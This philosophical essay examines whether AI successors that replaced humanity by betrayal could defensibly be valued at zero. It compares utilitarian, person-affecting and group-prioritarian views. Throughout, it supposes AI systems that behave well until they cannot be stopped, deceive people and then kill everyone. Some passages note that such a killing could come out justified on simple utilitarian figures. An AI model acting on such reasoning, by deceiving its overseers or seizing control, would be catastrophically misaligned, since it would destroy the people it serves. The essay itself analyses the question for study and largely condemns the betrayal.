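# Can a person alive today defensibly give zero value to AI successors that came about by betraying humanity?

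## The question, and what "zero value" can mean

AI successors are AI systems that replace humanity in controlling the future, and the later generations of AIs they create. Philosophers and engineers have argued since at least the 1980s over whether such a replacement could be good. It could happen peacefully, with people making way for minds they have come to admire. It could also happen through betrayal. AI systems might behave well while people could still switch them off, and then kill everyone. Or developers might promise the rest of humanity a helpful tool and deliver a successor instead.

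Suppose one of these things happens, and the successors go on to live long and happy lives. Can someone alive today defensibly say that such a future is worth nothing, or worth far less than its inhabitants' welfare suggests? The answer depends heavily on what "worth nothing" means. People can use the phrase to make at least five different claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

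### Who defends replacement

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for sufficiently worthy AIs to replace humanity. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, names the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) as early proponents. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, defends the view today and holds symposia on what he calls the "worthy successor". According to a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he means an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, not humanity, determine the future of life.

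The reporter Sigal Samuel attended one of these symposia, in New York in September 2025, for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. A researcher from one of the major AI companies told her it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. An invitation-only meeting of sympathisers is poor evidence of how common the view is, but it shows that some people who build AI hold it.

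The Gray Area, a podcast on which Samuel discussed her article, describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful successor. That view is stronger than the one defined above, since a successor might be acceptable without having any right to take over. Faggella's definition also involves a kind of consent, because it depends on what people would gladly prefer. AIs that take over by deceit never ask people what they prefer, so the worth of treacherous successors is an open question for successionists as well as for their opponents.

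### Who betrays, and whose lives are in question

Betrayal here means replacing humanity by breaking the trust of living people. The AIs may betray their makers, or the makers may betray everyone else. Either way, the lives being judged may be those of the betrayers or those of later AIs that took no part, so there are four cases.

It is easy to see why someone would want to give no value to the AIs that betrayed humanity, since they have good lives only because they killed for them. But the AIs they later create have wronged nobody and may be appalled by their own history.

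When developers are the betrayers, the guilty may be people who arranged to survive. A biologist at the New York gathering described something like this to Vox, a future in which humans merge with AI and only a select group makes it through. Judging that future partly means judging the lives of those people and any AIs that knowingly helped them. In the remaining case, the developers betray everyone without the AIs knowing. Even the first generation of successors is then innocent, and the developers may have deceived the AIs too.

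It is harder to separate the guilty from the innocent among AIs than among human wrongdoers and their children, because AIs can be copied. An AI could make a million copies of itself the day after the betrayal, each with the memories and character that led it to take part. Whether those copies also took part depends on one's view of personal identity.

### Four futures

The numbers in the examples below are invented. They count good life-years from the present day onwards, and one good life-year contains the same amount of welfare whoever lives it.

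| Future | What happens | Living people | Those who come after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Everyone dies and nothing follows | 0 | 0 |
| Continued | Living people live out their lives and human descendants follow | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ |
| Gift | Living people live out their lives and agree to hand over to AI successors | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Betrayal | The AIs, or their developers, deceive living people and kill them; AI successors follow | 0 | 10¹⁷ |

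The figure for living people comes from 8 billion people with 40 more good years each. The successors in Gift and Betrayal are identical in number, character and how well their lives go. "Betrayal" is capitalized when it means this particular future rather than the act.

Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, whoever has that welfare. On that view, Gift comes first and Betrayal a very close second, because the years that living people lose amount to about three millionths of the successors' total. Continued comes a distant third, with about a hundredth of the welfare of either. Under preference utilitarianism, what matters is how far beings get what they prefer. To rank the outcomes on that view, one would need to know, in addition to the life-years, how strongly the 8 billion people want not to die, what they want for the world after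 them, and what the successors want.

Everyone alive today dies in both Empty and Betrayal, so comparing them shows what a person thinks the successors' lives add. Gift and Betrayal contain the same successors, but in Betrayal somebody deceives and kills the people alive today, who lose 40 years each. Isolating the effect of the treachery on the value of a future therefore requires allowing for those lost years first.

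Partial valuation means giving AI successors some value, but less than an impartial count of their welfare would give. With these figures, someone who counts a successor's life-year as a tenth of a human one still ranks Betrayal well above Continued. The ranking reverses only when the weight falls to about a hundredth. People who feel certain that Continued is better therefore have a motive to give successors zero value, or very close to it.

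On these figures, nearly all the welfare in Betrayal belongs to beings who did nothing wrong, unless the betrayers live for an extremely long time or copy themselves on a vast scale. If a billion AIs carried out the betrayal and each lived for a thousand years, they would account for 10¹² life-years, one part in 100,000 of the successors' total.

### Five claims

Someone who calls Betrayal worthless might mean any of the following.

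1. *No status.* The successors are not moral patients, so nothing that happens to them matters for their own sake.
2. *No addition.* Creating the successors adds no value, though their welfare counts once they exist.
3. *No better than Empty.* The outcome as a whole is worth no more than Empty.
4. *Nothing to humans.* The outcome is worth nothing from a human standpoint.
5. *As if worthless.* Whatever the outcome is worth, one should act as if it were worth nothing.

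A moral patient is a being whose welfare or preferences matter for its own sake. *Moral Status* gives a formal analysis in terms of obligation, on which a being has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations, for its sake, about how they treat it. If dogs had no moral status, kicking a dog would be wrong only because of its effect on others, such as the owner. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, calls a being whose life can go better or worse for it a "welfare subject". He finds it plausible that every welfare subject has moral standing, and asks whether a being could have standing without being a welfare subject. The question arises because some of what people owe each other, such as respect, does not aim at anyone's welfare. A defender of the no-status claim may therefore have to show both that the successors have no welfare and that nobody owes them respect on other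 grounds.

A betrayal cannot show either. A man who betrays and murders his friends is still a moral patient, and a guard who tortures him in prison wrongs him. The usual ground for denying status to AIs is that they are not conscious, but that is unrelated to betrayal and would apply equally to the successors in Gift. It also conflicts with the assumption that the successors live good lives, so someone who relies on it is denying that the future in question could occur.

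The no-addition claim draws on more established ideas in moral philosophy. Many people accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is reason not to create a miserable being but no reason, for its own sake, to create a happy one. A person-affecting view can support the second half. On this view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for someone. If nobody creates the successors, there is no one for whom their absence is worse. Counted this way, Continued and Gift are each worth the 3.2 × 10¹¹ years of the living, while Empty and Betrayal are each worth nothing.

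This claim has two awkward features for an opponent of Betrayal, even though it seems to give the verdict they want. First, it excludes the 10¹⁵ life-years of human descendants in Continued as well as the successors' 10¹⁷, so someone who also values the long human future cannot rely on it. Second, it does not apply to AIs that already exist when one makes the judgement, so it gives full weight to the future welfare of an AI that is now plotting against humanity, but none to creating the innocent generations that come later.

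Someone who says that Betrayal is no better than Empty is judging the value of the whole outcome, and can still grant that every successor has a good life and that each life matters. They could hold this view for two different reasons. The first is that the wrong done to living people is bad enough in itself to cancel the good. With 8 billion victims and 10¹⁷ good life-years, the wrong to each victim would have to weigh as much as 12.5 million good years of life, and twice that if the number of successors doubled. The second is that the good lives add nothing to the value of the outcome because of how they came about, so their number makes no difference.

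The claim that Betrayal is worth nothing to humans rests on a distinction between agent-neutral value, which gives everyone the same reasons, and agent-relative value, which depends on who is judging and how they are related to what they judge. A parent, for example, may care more about her own child's school play than about a better one across town. Someone can accept that Betrayal contains a great deal of agent-neutral value and still say that it holds nothing for humans to care about. Samuel comes close to this in Vox, where she writes that value is "always value to someone" and that humans are valuable to themselves. But the successors are someone too, and their future has enormous value to them. Her premise supports giving that future zero value only if we add that what is valuable to the successors gives humans no reason to care, and many people do care about the lives of creatures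 that will never do anything for them.

The as-if claim is about how a person acts. A government can refuse to pay ransoms because paying would encourage more kidnapping, while still valuing the hostages' lives. Similarly, a person might believe that Betrayal contains 10¹⁷ excellent life-years and still refuse to let that weaken her resistance to it, because she fears what people or AIs would do if they expected her to relent.

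### Being a moral patient and wanting good things

Arguments about AI successors often conflate two properties that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates. The first is being a moral patient, for instance because the AI can suffer in a way that matters. The second is having preferences that we think it is good to satisfy. He thinks the two are related only in a complex and subtle way, and that the second matters more for the long-run future. He worries that compassionate people who start by arguing that we should care about AIs' welfare will end up arguing, without noticing, that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do.

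Optimists picture AI successors as children who spread through the universe making their own strange art. Christiano thinks it is just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe doing its own strange equivalent of maximising profit. Such a system might be conscious, and it might be cruel to torment it, but it would not follow that a universe full of its projects was a good use of the universe. An AI could also make good use of the universe without being conscious, because a machine that felt nothing might try to fill the galaxy with happy creatures and succeed.

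Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, similarly distinguish the danger of creating unaligned AI systems that threaten humanity from the danger of mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. They argue that if people create systems that merit moral consideration, avoiding both dangers will be extremely hard. So the same system may be both a threat and a moral patient, and deciding whether it is one does not settle whether it is the other.

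Someone judging Betrayal can therefore accept that the successors are moral patients whose lives go well for them, yet find little to value in the civilisation they build. How far these two judgments can diverge depends on what makes a life go well. If a good life is one in which a being gets what it wants, the automated PepsiCo could live 10¹⁷ good life-years by its own standard, and an observer could still find little to value in them. If a good life also requires friendship or understanding, then successors who live well already have something worth caring about. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that low opinions of such futures often rest on a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The evidence offered is a guess backed by a Twitter poll, but it is fair to warn against letting one vivid example stand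 for every possible successor.

### The pain case and the asteroid case

Two simple choices help to separate the five claims.

In the pain case, Betrayal is under way and nobody can stop it. One of the last people alive discovers a fault in the successors' design that will cause each of them a week of agony every year. She can correct it with a single keystroke, which would have no other effect.

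In the asteroid case, an asteroid that nobody can deflect will kill every human next month. People have discovered that a group of AIs has been plotting to deceive and replace humanity. The AIs run in a bunker that will survive the impact if someone shuts the door. If the AIs survive, 10¹⁷ good life-years follow; otherwise, the future is Empty.

| Claim | Pain case | Asteroid case |
|---|---|---|
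| No status | No reason to press the key | No reason to shut the door |
| No addition | Strong reason to press it | Reason to save the existing AIs, none to make later ones possible |
| No better than Empty | Reason to press it only if suffering can lower the outcome's value | Depends on whether the plot or the killing is what removes the value |
| Nothing to humans | No reason from the human standpoint, perhaps an impartial one | The same |
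| As if worthless | No reason, if one takes the claim literally | No reason, if one takes the claim literally |

The pain case is a problem for the claim that the successors have no moral status. A person who presses the key for the successors' own sake has accepted that they are moral patients. Someone could still refuse to press it on the ground that AIs feel nothing, but the successors' betrayal of humanity doesn't show that they feel nothing.

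The case also shows that the no-better claim needs careful wording. If the betrayal makes the successors' welfare count for nothing in the value of the outcome, then their agony counts for nothing too, and the keystroke doesn't improve the outcome. A defender can avoid this by claiming that happiness after a betrayal cannot make the outcome better than Empty, but suffering can make it worse. The defender then has to justify treating happiness and suffering differently. The procreation asymmetry offers a precedent, but it applies to all new beings, whether or not they came about through betrayal.

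The as-if claim also needs a limit. The ransom policy is meant to deny kidnappers what they want, which doesn't justify leaving people in pain when relieving it would require no sacrifice. Under a sensible version, people would give the successors' expected happiness no weight when deciding whether to resist a takeover, but would still treat the successors with ordinary decency.

In Betrayal, the successors' gain and humanity's loss come together, so it is easy to mistake anger about the loss for a judgment about the gain. In the asteroid case, humanity loses everything whatever one does, and the AIs are not to blame. If the reason Betrayal is worth no more than Empty is that its successors owe their future to a mass killing, that reason doesn't apply here, because these AIs killed nobody. Someone who still leaves the door open must have another reason. She may think that the plotters deserve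 to die, or distrust them too much to believe in the 10¹⁷ good years. She may want to keep to a policy of never rewarding treachery, even when humanity has no future left for the policy to protect. Or she may not care what happens after humans are gone.

Changing the details helps to tell these reasons apart. If the AIs in the bunker had taken no part in any plot, desert would no longer be a reason to let them die. If shutting the door took one minute from each living person's last month, the total loss would be about 15,000 life-years, compared with 10¹⁷. A person who refused even that would be giving the successors a weight so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. Christiano raises a question with a similar structure in Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. If humanity dies out and intelligent life evolves again many millions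 of years later, could people now leave a message that would reliably help it? Anyone who thinks such a message is worth some effort for that civilisation's own sake already values a future without human beings to some degree, so they cannot dismiss Betrayal merely because no humans are left in it.

### AI successors as a fallback

A published exchange considers a case close to the asteroid one. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine that runaway climate change or an incurable virus is slowly driving humanity to extinction. They regard extinction as a great loss and replacement as a last resort. They argue that if extinction becomes unavoidable, people should build humanoid robots that carry on the best of human character and knowledge, and use a machine-learning system to choose which traits to pass on.

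They think this would save part of the value embodied in the human world, all of which would be lost if humans went extinct without successors. The rest would be lost because they take the presence of sentient beings to be the primary source of value, and they expect that the robots would probably not be conscious, at least not in the way humans are. They give two reasons why some value would remain. The robots could behave morally, even self-sacrificingly, whether or not they were conscious. They might also manage to restart biological life and eventually bring back sentient beings. The second reason makes the robots valuable largely as a means to later conscious lives, so it would be much weaker if the attempt to restart life was sure to fail.

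Lavazza and Vilaça also consider an AI that kills humanity. They suggest it would be a "super-successor", since humans created and educated it, and it would incorporate much of what humans have been and done. They compare it to Cain, who kills his brother Abel and then has descendants, some good and some bad, whatever their ancestor did. The comparison works well for later generations of AIs that took no part in the killing. It supports the view that a murderer's grandchildren are not worth less than other people. It does not show that the murder left the world no worse, and it has little bearing on how to value Cain himself. Lavazza and Vilaça note that biological and digital entities differ. One difference is that an AI can be copied, so its descendants might mostly be copies of the AI that killed humanity.

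Erler treats the proposal as a form of insurance and doubts that it would help against a hostile AI. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of artificial successors, if it were ready in time, might thwart a rebel machine. Erler replies that a network strong enough to do that should also be able to stop the machine from destroying humanity, in which case the successors wouldn't be needed as a fallback. He accepts that a machine that killed everyone might be a satisfactory successor, but thinks it unlikely. In the standard scenarios, a powerful and typically unconscious system pursues a goal in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Its makers designed it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities anyone would want in a successor.

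His deeper doubt is about whether there is much value without consciousness. He asks how many people would choose to extend their lives by years spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they gained encyclopaedic knowledge or played superb chess. He thinks few would, and he is similarly unsure that a world of brilliant machines would have much value if nobody were there to notice what they do. The thought experiment is about what a person would want for herself, so it bears most directly on welfare. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable whoever or whatever has it can decline the extra years and still see some value in the machines' work.

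Neither side treats the killing itself as a reason to value the killer's future less. Erler doubts that a murderous AI would be conscious or have admirable qualities. His objection is therefore about whether the successors in Betrayal could exist as described. If they did exist, conscious and living well, it would not apply to them, and he says that the value of a world of conscious AIs with humanity's better qualities would be "less open to question".

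In a footnote, Lavazza and Vilaça respond to a reviewer who asked whether creating successors would be desirable only for us or for them as well. They answer that perpetuating value on earth can count as objectively good for every entity we can conceive of. Samuel takes the opposite position in Vox. If Lavazza and Vilaça are right, people have the same reason as anyone else to want value to continue, so "worth nothing to humans" can at most describe what people happen to care about.

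### What "defensible" may require

Whether a person can defensibly call Betrayal worthless depends on how strictly we read "defensible". In the weakest sense, a view is defensible if it is coherent, meaning that the person's judgements fit together. Some positions fail even this test. Someone who dismisses the successors because future beings do not count, and then praises Continued for its 10¹⁵ life-years of human descendants, has contradicted himself. But coherence is a weak standard, because a man who cared only about people born in his own village could meet it.

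A stricter standard is endorsement on reflection, which a view meets if the person would still hold it after learning the relevant facts, working through cases such as the keystroke and the bunker, and picturing the successors' lives in as much detail as those of the people they replaced. Some forms of zero may rest on anger, or on a picture of cold machinery, and people might abandon these on reflection. They might hold other forms more firmly. Since people can reach different conclusions, a view may be defensible in this sense for one person but not for another.

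A view is acceptable to others if the person who holds it could justify it to those it affects. Much depends on who is included in that group. Living people have an obvious interest in a norm that gives no credit to those who would kill them. The successors, if they ever exist, could complain that the norm gives their lives no value because of something most of them did not do. One can exclude the successors on the ground that they are not moral patients, or that beings who may never exist have no claim to be created, but then the argument rests on the no-status claim or the no-addition claim, which needs its own defence.

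The most demanding standard is truth. If some facts about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, then a view could be coherent, survive reflection and satisfy every living person, and still be mistaken. If value ultimately depends on what valuers care about, there is much less difference between a view being true and valuers endorsing it on reflection.

The five claims do not all need to meet the same standard. If someone says that Betrayal is worth nothing to her as a human being, she is describing her own standpoint, and perhaps all anyone can ask is that her view be coherent and that she has reflected on it. But if she says that Betrayal is no better than Empty, no matter who is judging, she is making a claim about the outcome itself and must be prepared to argue that people who value Betrayal more highly are wrong.

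## The impartial utilitarian objection

The people with most reason to value Betrayal highly are total utilitarians. Their case against zero has four premises.

- (a) Equal welfare counts equally, whatever the species or material of the being that has it.
- (b) The successors would have welfare.
- (c) How a being came to exist does not change what its welfare is worth.
- (d) There could be very many successors.

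They conclude that Betrayal is worth a great deal, even though it began with a crime.

The argument needs a fifth premise, that additional good lives improve an outcome. Without it, someone can accept the four listed premises and still hold the no-addition claim. Total utilitarianism and several rival theories include this premise, so the objection has force for many people who are not utilitarians.

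### Where the premises come from

Premise (a) goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes as in many ways the culmination of the classical utilitarian tradition. Sidgwick held that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's (a maxim listed in the short profile *Henry Sidgwick*). He also held that utilitarians should count the happiness of every being capable of pleasure and pain, not only humans, because he thought it arbitrary to exclude any of them.

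Peter Singer, who co-wrote a book on Sidgwick in 2014, applied the same idea to animals in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He uses "speciesism" to mean giving less weight to a being's interests merely because it belongs to another species, and he compares it to racism and sexism. Under his principle, a pig and a person in equal pain have an equal claim to relief, but their lives need not have equal value, since the person may lose more by dying if she has plans that death would cut short. This reasoning does not require a being to be biological. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes Singer as saying that a sentient AI would need a moral status at least like that of animals, and perhaps closer to that of most humans, depending on its cognitive abilities.

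Many people doubt premise (b) because they doubt that AIs could be conscious, but welfare may not require consciousness. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, Mogensen says that things can arguably go well or badly for any being with real desires, and that desire may not depend on subjective experience. Doubt about (b) must also be strong to change the utilitarian ranking. If someone gives the successors only a one-in-ten chance of having any welfare, Betrayal's expected value is still 10¹⁶ good life-years, ten times that of Continued.

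Premise (c) follows from how utilitarians assign value. They add up how well lives go, regardless of how those lives began. Anyone who thinks that a betrayal lowers the value of what it produces has to reject this premise.

Utilitarians can support premise (d) by citing Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who suggest that digital minds might be cheap to produce and might live through hundreds of subjective years in a short span of clock time. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) builds on this with the working assumption that the resources that support one happy human could support ten AIs, each with a hundred times her well-being. The same resources would then produce a thousand times as much well-being, so the hundredfold gap between Betrayal and Continued is modest by comparison.

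### The ranking of the four futures

On the total view, Gift leads Betrayal by only 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years. Betrayal would come first if killing everyone gave the successors even one extra life-year for every 300,000 they would have had anyway. That could happen if, for example, caring for 8 billion people for the rest of their lives used up resources that the successors could have used better.

Adding the victims' terror to the sum barely changes it. If each victim's terror outweighed a thousand good years of life, it would subtract 8 × 10¹² life-years, less than a ten-thousandth of the total. Betrayal would still exceed Continued by about 9.9 × 10¹⁶ life-years, roughly 300,000 times the years that living people lose.

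### Condemning the act and valuing the result

This ranking only compares outcomes, so it doesn't excuse the betrayers. On the simplest utilitarian account, they acted wrongly if some available alternative would have had better results. Waiting for people to agree to Gift would have been such an alternative, if the AIs could have done it. A utilitarian can call the killing the worst crime in history and still value the 10¹⁷ life-years that followed.

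Her condemnation is less secure if Gift was never possible. If people would always have refused to hand over, the AIs' only alternative to Betrayal was Continued, and the killing was justified on the simplest utilitarian account, given these figures. She can reply that nobody in the AIs' position could know the figures, and that agents who kill whenever their own calculations favour it will do far more harm than good overall. These replies give her grounds to condemn such plots in general, but they would not apply if the plotters somehow knew that they were right.

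Someone who wants a firmer condemnation of the betrayal can keep the impartial view of value and give up the utilitarian view of action. Hong notes that on some moral theories, people should not always create the most valuable world. On such a theory, murdering 8 billion people may be wrong whatever comes afterwards, and the successors' lives can still count in full. So a person does not need to give the successors zero value in order to condemn the betrayers.

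### Extinction with and without successors

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has used the impartial argument to challenge a common case for slowing down AI. Many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, argue that slowing AI down gives researchers time to make it safe and so reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe. They reason that such a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while delaying technological progress would lose only a little of it, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay.

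Barnett replies that the first step applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas AIs that did so could go on to build one across many galaxies. The argument therefore treats replacement by AIs as the end of civilisation, which an impartial utilitarian can't justify without showing that the AIs' civilisation would be worth less than a human one.

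He separates three moral perspectives that people tend to blend. Assuming that no human descendants follow in Gift, these perspectives rank the four futures as follows.

| Perspective | What matters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | The sum of welfare | Gift, Betrayal, Continued, Empty |
| Species-preserving | That the human species survives | Continued first, with nothing to choose between the others |
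| Present-person | How people now alive fare | Continued and Gift equal first, Betrayal and Empty equal last |

Barnett finds the first and third perspectives the most compelling. He rejects the second as speciesist, because on that view an AI civilisation could not, even in principle, be as valuable as a human one. He thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but on the first perspective he considers it unclear whether making AIs share human preferences does any good. Few humans are total utilitarians. Most want to leave nature as it is, even where other uses of the land would support more happy beings, and they spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. AIs with other preferences might do better or worse by utilitarian standards, and he sees no strong reason to expect either.

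From this he infers that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. This inference is weaker than the argument before it. Part of his evidence is that he has found few effective altruists arguing in writing that AIs will lack consciousness or pursue less valuable goals. That shows a gap in the literature, but advocates of delay could have other motives. They may care most about their own children, or think it unjust for a few companies to risk everyone's lives. Some may share Christiano's worry that successors could be moral patients and still do nothing worthwhile with the universe.

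One critic told Barnett that AIs will probably not care about the many things humans care about, so a universe under their control would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whose lights those were, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how parochial the phrase sounds. This is a good reply to someone who claims that human values have authority over everyone. It is weaker against someone who says only that she values these things, which is roughly what another critic said.

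Another criticism accepts utilitarianism. If humanity keeps control and later finds that AIs would make excellent successors, it can still hand over control, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Suppose the successors' lives are equally likely to be good or to be worth nothing. Betrayal then has an expected value of 5 × 10¹⁶. If people keep control, find out which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the good kind, the expected value is slightly higher, at 5.05 × 10¹⁶. But if they would refuse half the time even when the successors were good, it drops to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶. Barnett objects that talk of keeping options open already favours human values. The figures partly support him, because the option is worth little unless people would use it as a utilitarian would. Even when the option is worth a lot, it gives people a reason to wait but does not change the value of good successors.

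Barnett also compares replacement by AI to the way each human generation dies and gives way to the next. The comparison works for Gift, but in Betrayal the new generation kills the old one. People who accept that children may inherit the world don't think children may murder their parents to inherit it sooner.

### Replacement without force

The most explicit argument that people ought to let AIs replace them predates current AI systems. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller (2017) assumes that humans will one day be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including the capacity for love and joy. He also assumes that leaving out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy will be comparatively easy.

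He also defends the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. In support, he points out that most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, even though the people who would suffer most would owe their existence to our choice. If our actions determine who will exist, we can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, since we cannot raise or lower the welfare of particular future people. A duty to avoid the worse-off population is then hard to separate from a duty to choose the better-off one.

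Shiller concludes that humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial creatures, because resources are finite and these creatures could turn them into well-being more efficiently. He doesn't want anyone to die early, so he suggests that humans could have fewer children until no one was left. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty or merely the decent thing to do, and he accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy might permit people to have human children anyway.

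Shiller considers the objection that humanity adds to the diversity of the world. He answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, and that a token number of humans in small communities would preserve the species if its survival mattered. His answer would give little comfort to someone who wants Continued because she values human variety.

His argument supports Gift. He says that it does not justify forcing replacement on living people, and his principle applies only when they lose comparatively little. Whether that condition excludes Betrayal depends on how one measures the loss. Each victim loses everything she has left, but the victims' combined loss is three millionths of what the successors gain, which looks comparatively low. The principle can protect people only if one measures the loss for each victim.

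Although Shiller doesn't defend Betrayal, his premises make it hard to call the result worthless. If the prospect of such lives is a good enough reason for humanity to step aside, those lives cannot be worth nothing merely because nobody stepped aside willingly, unless premise (c) is false. Shiller allows that sceptics may treat his argument as a reductio, taking the unacceptable conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong. He suggests that they might deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever recognise them, find something irreplaceable in human beings, or hold that we owe future generations little. The last view is close to the no-addition claim and raises the same problem for anyone who values human descendants.

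### Counting groups as well as individuals

Hong wants an impartial reason to keep humanity in existence. He starts from the judgement that it would be wrong to replace humanity with AIs that enjoy far more well-being, and looks for a theory that supports this judgement while counting only welfare. The familiar theories do not support it. If one human in a happy population is replaced by ten AIs, each with a hundred times her well-being, both total and average welfare rise. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, must also approve, because ten very happy AIs add more value than one happy human, however steeply one discounts their extra happiness. On all three views, each further replacement is also an improvement, until no humans remain.

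Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups. One adds up the welfare of each group, applies a function *g* that makes each further unit count for less, and then adds the results:

value = *g*(total welfare of AIs) + *g*(total welfare of humans)

Suppose *g* is the square root function and there are 100 units of resources, each yielding 1 unit of welfare if it goes to humans and 1,000 if it goes to AIs.

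| Resources for humans | Value from AIs | Value from humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316.23 | 0 | 316.23 |
| 0.1 | 316.07 | 0.32 | 316.39 |
| 50 | 223.61 | 7.07 | 230.68 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent. If *g* is the natural logarithm, which flattens out faster, Hong finds that the best division is close to an even split. Humanity's share therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of function, and he doesn't claim to know which function is right.

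With the square root, Betrayal falls short of Gift by about 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.0003 per cent on the total view, so the theory lowers Betrayal's standing only slightly. More surprisingly, it does not support the view that Continued is better than Betrayal. Hong's formula favours sharing, so a future that belongs only to humans does badly on it. Continued and Betrayal each give one group nearly everything and the other nothing, and because *g* always rises, the 10¹⁷ life-years in Betrayal count for more than the 10¹⁵ in Continued, however quickly *g* flattens.

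He also adopts a principle that two outcomes are incomparable if they contain different groups. Without it, his theory would have the absurd implication that one could improve the world by splitting a population in two and slightly oppressing one half. If no AIs with welfare exist yet, then Continued and Empty contain only the human group, while Gift and Betrayal contain both. Betrayal is then neither better nor worse than Empty, nor equally good. This is the closest his theory comes to giving Betrayal zero value, but it doesn't help someone who wants to single out the treachery, because Gift is also incomparable with Empty. And once the plotting AIs exist and have welfare, every future contains both groups, so the outcomes are comparable again and Betrayal is far better than Empty.

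The theory also depends on what counts as a group, which Hong leaves partly open. The case for replacement returns if each individual is a group of one, because the theory then becomes ordinary prioritarianism. It also returns if humans and AIs form a single group, because the theory then becomes something like total utilitarianism.

### Whether humanity is the safer bet

According to a 2026 argument, even people with no preference for humans as such should want humanity to survive. Humans descend from an unbroken line of organisms that has adapted for billions of years, while AIs are recent products of design. Under a rule of thumb called the Lindy effect, we should expect things that have lasted longer to continue for longer, so humanity has the better prospects. AIs could be clever enough to destroy us and yet lack some trait that long-term survival requires, such as the right balance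 between changing too much and too little.

The supporting thought experiment replaces every ant with a new kind that is as intelligent as a pigeon but has no instinct to dig nests, leave scent trails or care for its young. The new ants would soon die out, because a pigeon's intelligence is not enough to work out what ordinary ants do without thinking.

The example is less convincing for AIs that can outwit the whole of humanity, since they might well work out what they need. AIs that learned from human writing would also start with much of what humans have discovered about survival. The rule of thumb can also misjudge new things, because every lasting institution was once new. Still, the risk the argument describes is real, and an impartial person should care about it, since a civilisation that kills its predecessors and then stagnates leaves nobody to try again.

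The risk affects premise (d) of the utilitarian objection. If the successors have a one in five chance of flourishing on the scale described and otherwise die out at once, the expected value of Betrayal falls from 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁶. Even if humanity were certain to achieve its 10¹⁵, the successors' chance would have to fall to about one in a hundred before Continued had the same expected value as Betrayal. Betrayal's expected value is zero only if the successors are certain to fail. The argument from risk concerns what to expect beforehand, so it does not reduce the value of a Betrayal in which the successors have in fact flourished.

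### Where impartial premises lead

People who find these rankings absurd may suspect that something is wrong with the premises. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) examine this suspicion in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on animals, AI and morality. They show how quickly respectable assumptions lead to giving humanity a much lower priority. Suppose that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. We would then owe the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive as much concern as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the human population.

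Their argument about AI relies on rights rather than on adding up pleasure. If any being that can deliberate consciously at a human level deserves at least equal rights, and AIs soon reach that level, then a large population of AIs with interests opposed to ours would have a powerful claim against us. They consider it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that humans stand just above the one threshold that matters, superior to every animal but never inferior to anything people might build. But this argument does not support treachery, because if humans and AIs have equal rights, the killing in Betrayal violates the rights of 8 billion people.

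Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find that all three books they review stop short of radical conclusions. Jeff Sebo, for instance, argues in *The Moral Circle* that people may for now give some priority to themselves and those close to them, partly because they are better placed to help them. He adds that humanity might eventually have a duty to devote most of its resources to nonhumans. The reviewers doubt that his principles justify so much moderation. They do not say whether to accept the demotion of humanity or reject the premises that imply it.

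In Qureshi and Wiblin's interview, Mogensen discusses related arguments that human extinction would be desirable, for example because people cause animals to suffer. He takes these arguments seriously but still thinks we should regard extinction as very bad.

If we reject a conclusion this way, we learn that some premise is false, but not which one or by how much. Partial valuation with a weight just under a hundredth is enough to rank Continued above Betrayal. A person who adopts it has abandoned premise (a), but she still gives Betrayal a value of nearly 10¹⁵ human life-years. She needs a further argument to lower the weight from just under a hundredth to zero.

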